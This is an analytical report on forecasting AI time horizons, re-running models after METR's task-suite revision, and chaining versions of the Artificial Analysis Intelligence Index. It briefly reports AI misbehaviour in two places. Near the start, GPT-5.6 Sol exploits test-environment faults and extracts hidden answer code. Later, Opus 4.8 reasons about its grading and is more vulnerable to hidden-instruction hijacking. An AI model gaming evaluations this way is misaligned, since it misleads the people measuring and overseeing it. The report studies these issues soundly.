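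Some later models have no clear result to compare with a prediction. METR (2026) began to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model had exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A forecast for such a model has to specify whether runs that involve cheating count as successes.

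METR has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measuring a 40-hour horizon requires such tasks, but predictions based on results from the old tasks may not apply to the new ones.

### When the old relation stops holding

The relation between capability and horizon can change when developers change how they train models. In Donahue's data, GPT-4 has a capability of 85 and Claude 3 Opus 112, yet both have a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 are also 27 points apart, but their horizons are 100 and 719 minutes. The later models were trained to reason step by step, which probably helps more on long tasks than on the question-and-answer tests behind many older scores. No single straight line fits both periods well. The typical leave-one-out error was 22% when the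 fit included all 19 models and 9% when it included only the recent group. Dropping the oldest models can therefore improve a prediction, but not an estimate of the long-run trend.

Predictions can also be wrong because developers' models have different strengths. Donahue gives Meta's Muse Spark a capability of 168, the same as Claude Opus 4.5, and so predicts a horizon of about five hours. But Muse Spark's score came partly from images and health questions, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, it scored 59.0% against 65.4% for Opus 4.6. Its horizon could well be shorter than predicted. The opposite may have happened with Opus 4.6, which Donahue suspects Anthropic trained specifically for long independent work. Fitting the line to one company's models avoids part of this problem, which may be one reason the AECI line fitted so closely, but it also leaves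 fewer models to fit.

The largest uncertainty comes from going beyond the old data. Mythos Preview was about 10 points above any model with a measured horizon, and Donahue tried six curves on the full set of 19 models:

| Curve | $R^2$ | Prediction for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0.978 | 7.7 hours |
| Power law | 0.906 | 10.1 hours |
| Sigmoid | 0.970 | 11.8 hours |
| Straight line | 0.946 | 15.9 hours |
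| Two joined lines | 0.972 | 16.8 hours |
| Quadratic | 0.959 | 27.1 hours |

All six curves fit the old models well, but the highest prediction is 3.5 times the lowest. A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee a good prediction, since the curve with the best fit gives Mythos Preview a shorter horizon than METR had already measured for the weaker Opus 4.6. Predictions from saturated tests are also unreliable. Mythos Preview scored 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, only two points above the previous best in the data, and a line based on that test alone predicted a horizon of 5.4 hours.

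Even an accurate prediction of METR's figure is specific to METR's tasks and its estimates of how long they take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those estimates, as large as the usual differences between people, would change all horizons by a factor of 2.3. The error wouldn't make a forecast of METR's next result less accurate, because the old horizons contain it too, but it would change how much human work that result represents.

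*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. Its evidence includes company data of the kind in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That would put the 50% horizon for this work at two or three hours, far below METR's 16 hours for a model tested seven months earlier. The models, tasks and scoring all differ, so the gap doesn't show that METR's figure is wrong, but it does mean that we shouldn't treat a predicted 40-hour horizon as a week of ordinary research work.

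### What Anthropic carried over to Opus 4.8

Developers also compare a new model with earlier ones to decide how much to test it. If the new model is no more capable than one the developer has already assessed, any conclusion that rested on the earlier model's limits should hold for the new one too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, uses this argument. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 was more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but not more capable than Mythos Preview.

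| Subject | Fresh evidence on Opus 4.8 | Evidence carried over |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | An AECI value from 11 tests | The earlier analysis of the rate of progress, which uses only frontier models |
| Automation of AI research | Examples of failures from about 5,600 internal sessions | The finding that Mythos Preview had not doubled the pace of progress and could not replace senior researchers |
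| Chemical and biological weapons | Automated biology tests and an organic chemistry test | Expert red-teaming and trials with human participants on Mythos Preview |
| Cybersecurity | New runs of several tests, with and without safeguards | Little |

On the 11 tests, Opus 4.8 had an AECI of 155.5, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had used 25 tests for earlier releases. If all the tests were equally informative, using only 11 would make the standard error about 50% larger. But Anthropic recalculated all three values on the same 11 tests, so the comparison doesn't mix test sets of different sizes.

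On the AECI, Opus 4.8 is a third of the way from Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview, but its position varies widely by skill, which is why the separate biology and cybersecurity tests matter. It scored 78.8% on reproducing known software vulnerabilities, 57% of the way from Opus 4.7's 73.1% to Mythos Preview's 83.1%. On building complete attacks on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, it scored 8.8%, only 11% of the way from Opus 4.7's 1.2% to Mythos Preview's 70.8%. On a virology exam, it scored slightly below Opus 4.7.

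Two of the biology results went against the general conclusion. In a test of evading DNA order screening, the grading script passed Opus 4.8 on seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview on none. Anthropic believes the script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. If so, the test can't show which model is stronger.

Opus 4.8 also did slightly better than Mythos Preview at predicting how well RNA sequences would work, with a rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.77. Anthropic then analyzed only the top 5% of sequences, where the correlation was −0.03 for Opus 4.8 and 0.21 for Mythos Preview. This makes practical sense because those are the sequences a designer would make. But Anthropic chose this measure after seeing a result that didn't fit, so it is weaker evidence than a measure chosen beforehand.

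For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran no new staff survey on whether the model could replace its researchers, and wrote that both conclusions about AI research "carry over directly" from Mythos Preview. This is reasonable to the extent that the ranking of the models is right, but it does not confirm the conclusions a second time. If Anthropic had overlooked something in Mythos Preview, the Opus 4.8 assessment would contain the same mistake. For Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic did get new outside evidence on the question from METR (2026), which had ten business days of access and ran five tasks.

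The argument also covers only risks that depend on how capable a model is. Opus 4.8 was more capable than Opus 4.7 but less robust to some attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions. During training, it also reasoned more often about how its answers would be graded. Anthropic found both problems by running new tests of the model's behaviour, and a capability ranking would not have revealed either. Anthropic also had to consider new risks from use by other AI developers and governments, because the earlier assessment of Mythos Preview had not covered general release.

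## Re-running older models when the tests change

The time horizons that Donahue and others tried to predict can also change after publication. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with more tasks and a new harness, and re-ran 14 older models on it. Comparing the old and new values for these models shows how much changing the tests alone can shift a trend.

### How METR fits a time horizon

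Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon. Calculating it requires a set of tasks, the time a skilled person needs for each one, and a record of the model's passes and failures over several attempts. METR describes the probability of success with this curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate $p$ is

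$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 1 should pass 80% of attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. With a $\beta$ of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be 12 minutes instead of 30. Claude Opus 4.6 has a $\beta$ of about 0.6, since its 50% horizon is 12 hours and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

The fit finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

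METR fits each model separately, so new results for GPT-5 can't change GPT-4's horizon, whereas they could change its ECI score. Human task times make the models comparable. In principle, they should also make different task suites comparable, because an hour of human work is the same in both. METR was able to check this with Time Horizon 1.1.

### What changed in version 1.1

METR added 73 tasks to the original 170 and removed 15, for a total of 228. It also changed the definition or human completion time of 53 of the remaining original tasks, often because a description was confusing, the scoring was wrong, or a model could pass by exploiting a loophole. Only 102 tasks, 45% of the new suite, stayed the same. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

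METR changed its harness at the same time, moving from Vivaria, software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models with horizons on the old suite. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR also skipped models that had been far behind the best when they came out, since they were unlikely to affect the trend. Before the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview were withdrawn, METR ran both models on the new tasks in the old harness.

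The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 [4.0–16.1] | 3.6 [1.6–7.5] | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] | +7% |
| o3 | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 [44–144] | 101 [58–170] | +18% |
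| GPT-5 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] | +11% |

The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell and those of the later models rose, so the trend became steeper. The gaps between neighbouring models also changed. The November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version's on the old suite, but the two were almost equal on the new one. Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 109% to 50%.

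Adding more long tasks made the horizon estimates for strong models more precise. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### The effect on the trend

| Period | Doubling time, version 1 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

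The first row reuses the old values at the early end, so its reassuring result is not independent confirmation. METR calls this a hybrid trend and notes that the points now fit a straight line slightly less well.

If GPT-2's horizon had also fallen 35% on new tasks, the long trend would have changed only a little. Lee puts GPT-2's horizon at about two seconds. Combined with GPT-5's new value, that estimate implies that horizons doubled about every 187 days between GPT-2's release in February 2019 and GPT-5's in August 2025. Cutting GPT-2's horizon by 35% would shorten the doubling time to 178 days. An error in one value matters less when the two models are many doublings apart.

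Choosing a later starting year changes the result even more than changing the tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 110 days, which is between METR's new figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

The revision also matters for forecasts. Two weeks before it, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Extending the old post-2023 trend from the old value for Opus 4.5 gives 26 hours at that date. Using the new trend and value gives 45 hours, although no model had improved.

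### Joining an old value to a new one

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 877 days apart. If their horizons are $h_1$ and $h_2$, the doubling time between them is

$$T = \frac{877}{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}$$

| GPT-4 value | GPT-5 value | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 5.4 minutes | Old, 138 minutes | 4.68 | 188 days |
| New, 3.5 minutes | New, 214 minutes | 5.93 | 148 days |
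| Old, 5.4 minutes | New, 214 minutes | 5.31 | 165 days |

An analyst who re-ran only GPT-5 would get 165 days, which is not the rate on either suite because it includes GPT-5's rise on the new tasks but not GPT-4's fall. The result looks like a sensible compromise only because the two models moved in opposite directions.

When both models' scores move in the same direction between suites, mixing old and new scores can give a gap outside the range of the two suites. Opus 4.5 is 1.07 doublings above GPT-5 on the old suite and 0.58 above it on the new one, but comparing GPT-5's old score with Opus 4.5's new score gives a gap of 1.21 doublings. This mistake is easy to make with a recent predecessor, because its old score still looks current.

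### Was it the tasks or the harness?

Re-running a model on new tasks in a new harness can't show which of the two changed its score. To separate the two effects, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
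| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

When METR compared success rates task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect. The other three models showed no significant difference, even though Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 34% longer in Inspect. Across models, only three of the 170 tasks had significantly different success rates, which could easily be chance.

METR also ran three models on the new tasks in both harnesses, and the gaps between the harnesses nearly disappeared. The horizons in Vivaria and Inspect were 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. Changing both the tasks and the harness raised o3's horizon from 94 to 119 minutes. Changing the tasks first raised it to 116, and changing the harness then added three. But changing the harness first lowered it to 78, and changing the tasks then raised it to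 119. Either the harness's effect on o3 depended on the tasks, or one of the four results was off by chance. In both cases, the tasks account for most of the change.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 gives cleaner evidence because METR used Vivaria both times it measured the model. The 35% fall between the two measurements must therefore come from the change in tasks or from chance.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it added them without strict selection criteria. Two tasks that take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. If the added short tasks were harder for models than old ones of the same length, and the added long tasks were easier, weak models' horizons would fall and strong models' would rise. Overestimated human times could also raise the strong models' horizons. METR suspects that most of its longest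 tasks have overestimated times, and found that capping every task at eight hours lowers recent models' horizons by 10–15%. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, so overestimated times are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

GPT-4's large fall may also exaggerate the difference between the suites. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Both GPT-4 versions have horizons in that range, so a small change in their success rates can move their horizons a long way, and a fall from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes may correspond to a small difference in measured ability. By the same reasoning, Fithian concludes that going from 3 to 30 minutes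 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

Most of the new horizons are inside the old 95% intervals, although the November version of GPT-4 is just outside, at 3.6 minutes against a lower limit of 4.0. The intervals for the post-2023 doubling times also overlap, at 129 to 211 days for the old suite and 107 to 161 for the new one. These overlaps don't establish that nothing has changed.

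But the intervals answer a different question. METR calculates them by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. They show how much a result might vary if METR had started with an entirely different set of tasks. The two suites have many tasks in common, so an unusually easy task that stayed in the suite affects both results and partly cancels out of the difference between them. The variance of the difference is

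$$\sigma_d^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of the two estimates. The intervals suggest standard deviations of about 21 and 14 days, and the estimates differ by 34.5 days.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 days | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 18 days | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 13 days | 2.7 |

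If the two doubling-time estimates are uncorrelated, the difference between them is well within the noise. It becomes significant at the 5% level once their correlation passes about 0.55, which is plausible with so many shared tasks, but the published intervals don't give the correlation. An analyst could estimate it from METR's public data by drawing one sample of the shared tasks, using it in both fits, and recording the difference in doubling time. Repeating this thousands of times would give an interval for the difference. The comparison should use the same models in both fits, which METR's does not quite do.

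A significant difference between the doubling times would mean that the two suites measure slightly different things, but it would not show which doubling time is right. The choice would depend on which suite's tasks better represent the work of interest. METR considers the new suite better overall because it has more long tasks and fewer faulty ones. That is a good reason to use its values throughout, but it doesn't mean that the 131-day estimate corrects an arithmetic mistake.

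### A correction without new runs

On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in the fit itself. The old code did not simply maximise the likelihood. As METR explains, it maximised

$$10 \ln L - \beta^2$$

where $\ln L$ is the weighted log-likelihood. The second term is a form of regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values. Here it pulled every $\beta$ towards zero and made the curves slightly too flat.

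This mattered most for the strongest models. Most tasks are shorter than these models' horizons, so the data determine the upper part of the curve, and the 50% point has to be extrapolated. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. If a model passes 80% of attempts at 70-minute tasks, its 50% horizon is 11.8 hours with a $\beta$ of 0.60 and 14.5 hours with a $\beta$ of 0.55. For weak models, the penalty tended to shorten the 50% horizon.

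The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on early ones. In an interview quoted by Lee, METR's Joel Becker had put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, and the corrected value is just under 12. METR had kept the result of every attempt, so it could refit all the models, including withdrawn ones, without running them again. Correcting only the newest models would have created another mixed series.

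The stored results also let analysts test other choices. METR tried these changes on Opus 4.6:

- Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut its 50% horizon by 40%, to about seven hours. The main cause was its high scores on a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.
- Replacing its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with passes lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9. Better results produced a shorter horizon because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve.
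- Requiring all models to have the same slope also shortened the horizon. This version predicted results on held-out task families better than the standard fit, which suggests that the separate slopes add more noise than information.

Alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. That is a large change for one model, but it is only about 0.6 of a doubling. Opus 4.6 is nearly eight doublings above the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so lowering its horizon by 35% would lengthen the doubling time between them by about 9%.

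An outside reanalysis by ErnestScribbler reached a similar conclusion about the human times. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying all horizons by a similar factor leaves their ratios almost the same. The exception might be a bias that grows with task length. If METR's more skilled testers took the harder tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler could not check whether this happened with the public data.

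But refitting stored results can't show how a model would have done on tasks it never attempted, so no reanalysis of the old runs could have revealed GPT-4's fall on the new suite.

### Changes since March 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger suite nearly saturated. By May, Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what METR could measure reliably. METR's website keeps the original horizons as a separate series that ends in November 2025, so readers are less likely to mix the two series by accident.

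On 20 November METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, it includes open-ended tasks as well as much longer ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged whether these were useful and found that none were. Re-running an old model on such a task takes staff time as well as computing time. The judges' standards can also change between rounds, so they should score old and new models' work together, without knowing which model produced it.

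News reports can mix versions too. Newsroom America wrote that the original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. The original estimate was seven months, and four months is close to the post-2023 rate on version 1.1.

### Which old models to re-run

According to METR, a full evaluation on version 1.1 takes about 1,000 runs, so re-running every old model is rarely practical. If the harness has not changed, the analyst can save money by running only the new and altered tasks. In METR's revision, 113 of the 228 tasks would need new runs. Another 13 had changed only in their human times, so they needed only a new fit.

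**Models near the ends of the trend are the best ones to re-run first**, because they have the most influence on its slope. In a line fitted to five models released a year apart, an error of one doubling in the first or last model changes the slope by 0.2 doublings a year, while the same error in the middle model doesn't change it. One model from the middle is still worth including, because it can show whether the trend bends.

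**Re-running at least two models at each end is safer than re-running one.** Re-running only GPT-5 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would have shown the doubling time falling by 21%, the same as METR's full comparison since 2023. That match was partly luck. The fall would have been 12% with Opus 4.5 in place of GPT-5, or 32% with the November version of GPT-4 in place of the March one.

**The shared models should span different levels of ability.** Results from models measured on both suites can be used to convert the remaining old values, but the conversion may depend on how strong the model is. Applying GPT-5's 55% rise to the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would have given 8.4 minutes, but the measured value was 3.5 minutes. A few of the shared models should also run on both sets of tasks in both harnesses, as o3 did.

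**Models that are about to be withdrawn should be run first.** METR tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 without waiting for the new harness. Without that run, METR would have had no new value for the oldest model in its post-2023 trend. Saving every attempt in full also lets evaluators correct the grading or the fit after a model is withdrawn.

**Runs that are almost certain to fail add little information and can be left out.** With a horizon of 3.5 minutes and a $\beta$ of 1, a model should pass fewer than 1% of attempts at eight-hour tasks, which are probably among the most expensive to run. A few trial runs are enough to check that the model can't do these tasks.

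Sometimes the money is better spent on timing people on the tasks than on re-running older models. Lee reports that METR pays human testers at least $50 an hour. One eight-hour attempt at each of the 26 long tasks without a measured human time would cost at least $10,400, and probably more, since many tasks are longer and some attempts fail. Better human times would improve the horizon estimate for every model that has attempted those tasks, including models that nobody can run again.

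## Joining an index across versions when its tests are replaced

METR kept 45% of its tasks unchanged in its revision. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which ranks language models by their average score on several tests, has changed much more. None of the ten tests in its January 2026 version remains in its original form. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the tests and publishes the index, has rescored few of the older models since the latest major revision. Anyone who wants a long series from this index therefore has to join the versions.

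### Why harder tests lower every score

The index is a fixed-weight average:

$$I = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is a model's score on test $k$ as a percentage, and $w_k$ is the test's weight, which is the same for every model. The weights add up to 1. Replacing one test with another of the same weight $w$ changes a model's total by $w(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$.

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 97% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and 12% on CritPt, a set of unpublished physics research problems. If CritPt replaced AIME 2025 at a 10% weight, GPT-5.2's index score would fall by 8.5 points. A model with 60% on AIME 2025 and 0% on CritPt would lose 6 points. Both scores would fall because the index is an average and, unlike the ECI, has no term for a test's difficulty.

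### The published version history

The table follows the history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which gives only dates for version 2.0.

| Version and start | Removed | Added or upgraded | Weights and grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, February 2025 | – | – | – |
| 2.1, 5 August 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, IFBench (following instructions) | New weights |
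| 2.2, 6 August 2025 | – | AA-LCR (long documents) | New weights |
| 3.0, September 2025 | – | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line work), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support); also lists MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench as included | New weights |
| 4.0, January 2026 | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt | Four categories at 25% each |
| 4.1, June 2026 | IFBench | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking in place of τ²-Bench Telecom | Agents 34%, coding 24%, science 24%, general 18% |
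| 4.1.1, August 2026 | – | Newer τ³-Banking tasks | New grading models for three tests |
| 4.2, September 2026 | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase (long office projects), GDP.pdf (professional documents) | New weights; SciCode, a coding test, regraded |
| 4.3, September 2026 | τ³-Banking | AutomationBench-AA (business software), Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Category weights unchanged |
| 5.0, October 2026 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, a hard subset of CritPt v2 | Four categories at 25% each |
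| 5.0.1, November 2026 | – | – | All models regraded on CritPt v2 |

### The break at version 4.0

In December 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied for first on the index with 73 points, according to Aigazine and *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. Claude Opus 4.5 had 70, according to Aigazine. Weeks later, all three models scored 50 or less on version 4.0 of the index, The Decoder reported.

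| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Points lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (highest reasoning effort) | 73 | 50 | 23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 | 25 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | 21 | 0.70 |

Some reports from early 2026 list GPT-5.2 at 51 points instead of 50. Artificial Analysis revised the GDPval-AA ratings while version 4.0 was in use, which may explain the difference.

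Adding the same constant to every score cannot convert one version of the index to the other. Opus 4.5 went from three points behind Gemini 3 Pro to one point ahead. Rounding can change each model's loss between versions by up to a point, so Gemini 3 Pro lost at least two points more than Opus 4.5. VentureBeat reports that Artificial Analysis estimates the index's 95% interval at less than ±1%, based on repeated runs of certain models. The one-point lead could be due to chance, but the four-point swing is hard to explain by chance.

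AA-Omniscience accounts for part of the swing. It scores accuracy and the avoidance of false answers separately, each with a weight of 6.25%. Version 3.0 gave no credit for avoiding false answers. Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%, which together add 4.1 points to its total. Opus 4.5 gained 5.3 points, because its lower hallucination rate of 58% more than offset its lower accuracy of 43%.

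### Adding a constant or multiplying by a ratio

The simplest way to join the versions is to subtract the average loss from every old score. A second way is to multiply every old score by the average ratio of new to old scores. An analyst can test both methods by predicting each model's version 4.0 score from its old score and the average loss or ratio of the other two models.

| Model | Actual score | Predicted with a constant | Predicted with a ratio |
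|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | 46.0 | 47.0 |

Errors of two or three points are as large as the differences between these competing models. Neither method can reproduce the change in ranking, because adding one constant to all the old scores, or multiplying them all by one positive ratio, keeps them in the same order.

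The choice of method matters far more for older models. For a model with 30 points on version 3.0, subtracting the constant gives 7 points on the version 4.0 scale, while multiplying by the ratio gives about 20. For a model with 20 points, the results are −3 and about 14. Three leading models with nearly equal scores are not enough to show which method is more accurate.

The change from version 4.0 to 4.1 provides a wider range of models. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists version 4.0 scores from 7 June. Claude Fable 5 came out two days later, and its score is from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the version 4.1 scores on 16 June.

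| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | 11.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 10.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 7.5 |

The three strongest models lost about 5 points and most of the others about 11, so the new version spread the models out. A constant leaves the distances between models unchanged, and a ratio below 1 shrinks them, which is the wrong direction here. The typical error (root mean square) is 2.8 points with a constant and 3.3 with a ratio. A straight line fitted to the seven models reduces it to 2.0:

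$$I_{4.1} = 1.45\, I_{4.0} - 33.9$$

The line is useful between about 50 and 65 points, but not for much weaker models. It would give any model below about 23 points on version 4.0 a negative score on version 4.1, which is impossible.

### Chaining over several versions

Chaining measures each gain within a single version and links the gains through models scored on both versions. Suppose an analyst wants to know how far GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53 on version 4.3, is ahead of GPT-5.1. On version 3.0, Gemini 3 Pro was three points ahead of GPT-5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025), so GPT-5.1 had about 70 points. Although both models being compared are OpenAI's, the models that link them can come from any company.

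| Version | Through OpenAI models | Through Claude models | Through Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2: +3 | GPT-5.1 to Opus 4.5: 0 | GPT-5.1 to Gemini 3 Pro: +3 |
| 4.0 | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5: +10.2 | Opus 4.5 to Fable 5: +15.9 | Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro: +9.2 |
| 4.1 | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol: +4 | Fable 5 to Opus 5: +1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.6 Sol: +13 |
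| 4.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra: +6 | Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra: +2 | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra: +6 |
| Total gain | 23.2 | 18.9 | 31.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra in version 3.0 points | 93 | 89 | 101 |
| The same, multiplying ratios | 106 | 98 | 126 |

The version 4.1 scores for Opus 5 (61) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) come from *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, and the version 4.3 scores come from Artificial Analysis.

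The measured gain ranges from 19 to 31 points, depending on which models link the versions. Three of the six results are above 100, the highest score the index allows. The Gemini chain gives the largest gain because Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by more than 11 points in the change to version 4.1. Its weakness on the new tests makes the step up to GPT-5.6 Sol look like 13 points of progress.

Errors also build up with each join. The standard deviation across models of the points lost is 2.0 at the first join, 3.1 at the second, and 2.8 for the change from version 4.1 to 4.3, where Fable 5 and Opus 5 each lost 10 points, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 16. If the errors are independent, a chain that uses one model at each join has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the errors all have the same sign, they add up to about 8 points.

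Using more models at each join reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the error that comes from strong and weak models losing different amounts. The linking models should therefore be about as strong as the models being converted. Skipping versions where possible also helps. Fable 5 has scores on versions 4.1 and 4.3, so the chain above needs no separate joins at 4.1.1 and 4.2.

### Refitting the component scores

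Some tests stay in the index when others are replaced, which the total score doesn't show. Seven of the ten tests in version 4.0 were already in version 3.0. An analyst could get a consistent score for both groups of models by averaging only those seven, but eventually no tests are shared between versions. By version 5.0, only some of version 4.0's ten tests remained, all in revised forms such as AA-Omniscience v1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

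An IRT fit to the component scores, like the one behind the ECI, avoids this problem if each revised test counts as a separate test. A model from 2023 then doesn't need a score on version 5.0, as long as scores from enough later models connect its tests to the current ones.

The newsletter writer datamager built such a scale after finding that the index kept resetting. On it, the best model with downloadable weights reached GPT-5's level of 1571 in January 2026, about five months after GPT-5 came out. Comparing the totals published at the two dates would not have shown this, because Artificial Analysis released versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the index in between.

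Artificial Analysis now publishes its own IRT scale, the Progress Index. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, the scale appeared alongside version 5.0, covers major language models released since November 2022 and draws on Epoch AI's method. It has the weaknesses of any IRT fit but doesn't require one constant or ratio to work for every model.

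### Frozen Elo values, fixed normalization and regrading

Artificial Analysis also tries to keep scores stable within a version. This is hardest for tests such as AA-Briefcase, where part of the score comes from judges comparing two models' work. The results become Elo ratings, and a model's rating can change whenever a new rival joins. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes the rating used in the index when it adds a model. It converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1 with a fixed formula:

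$$s = \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

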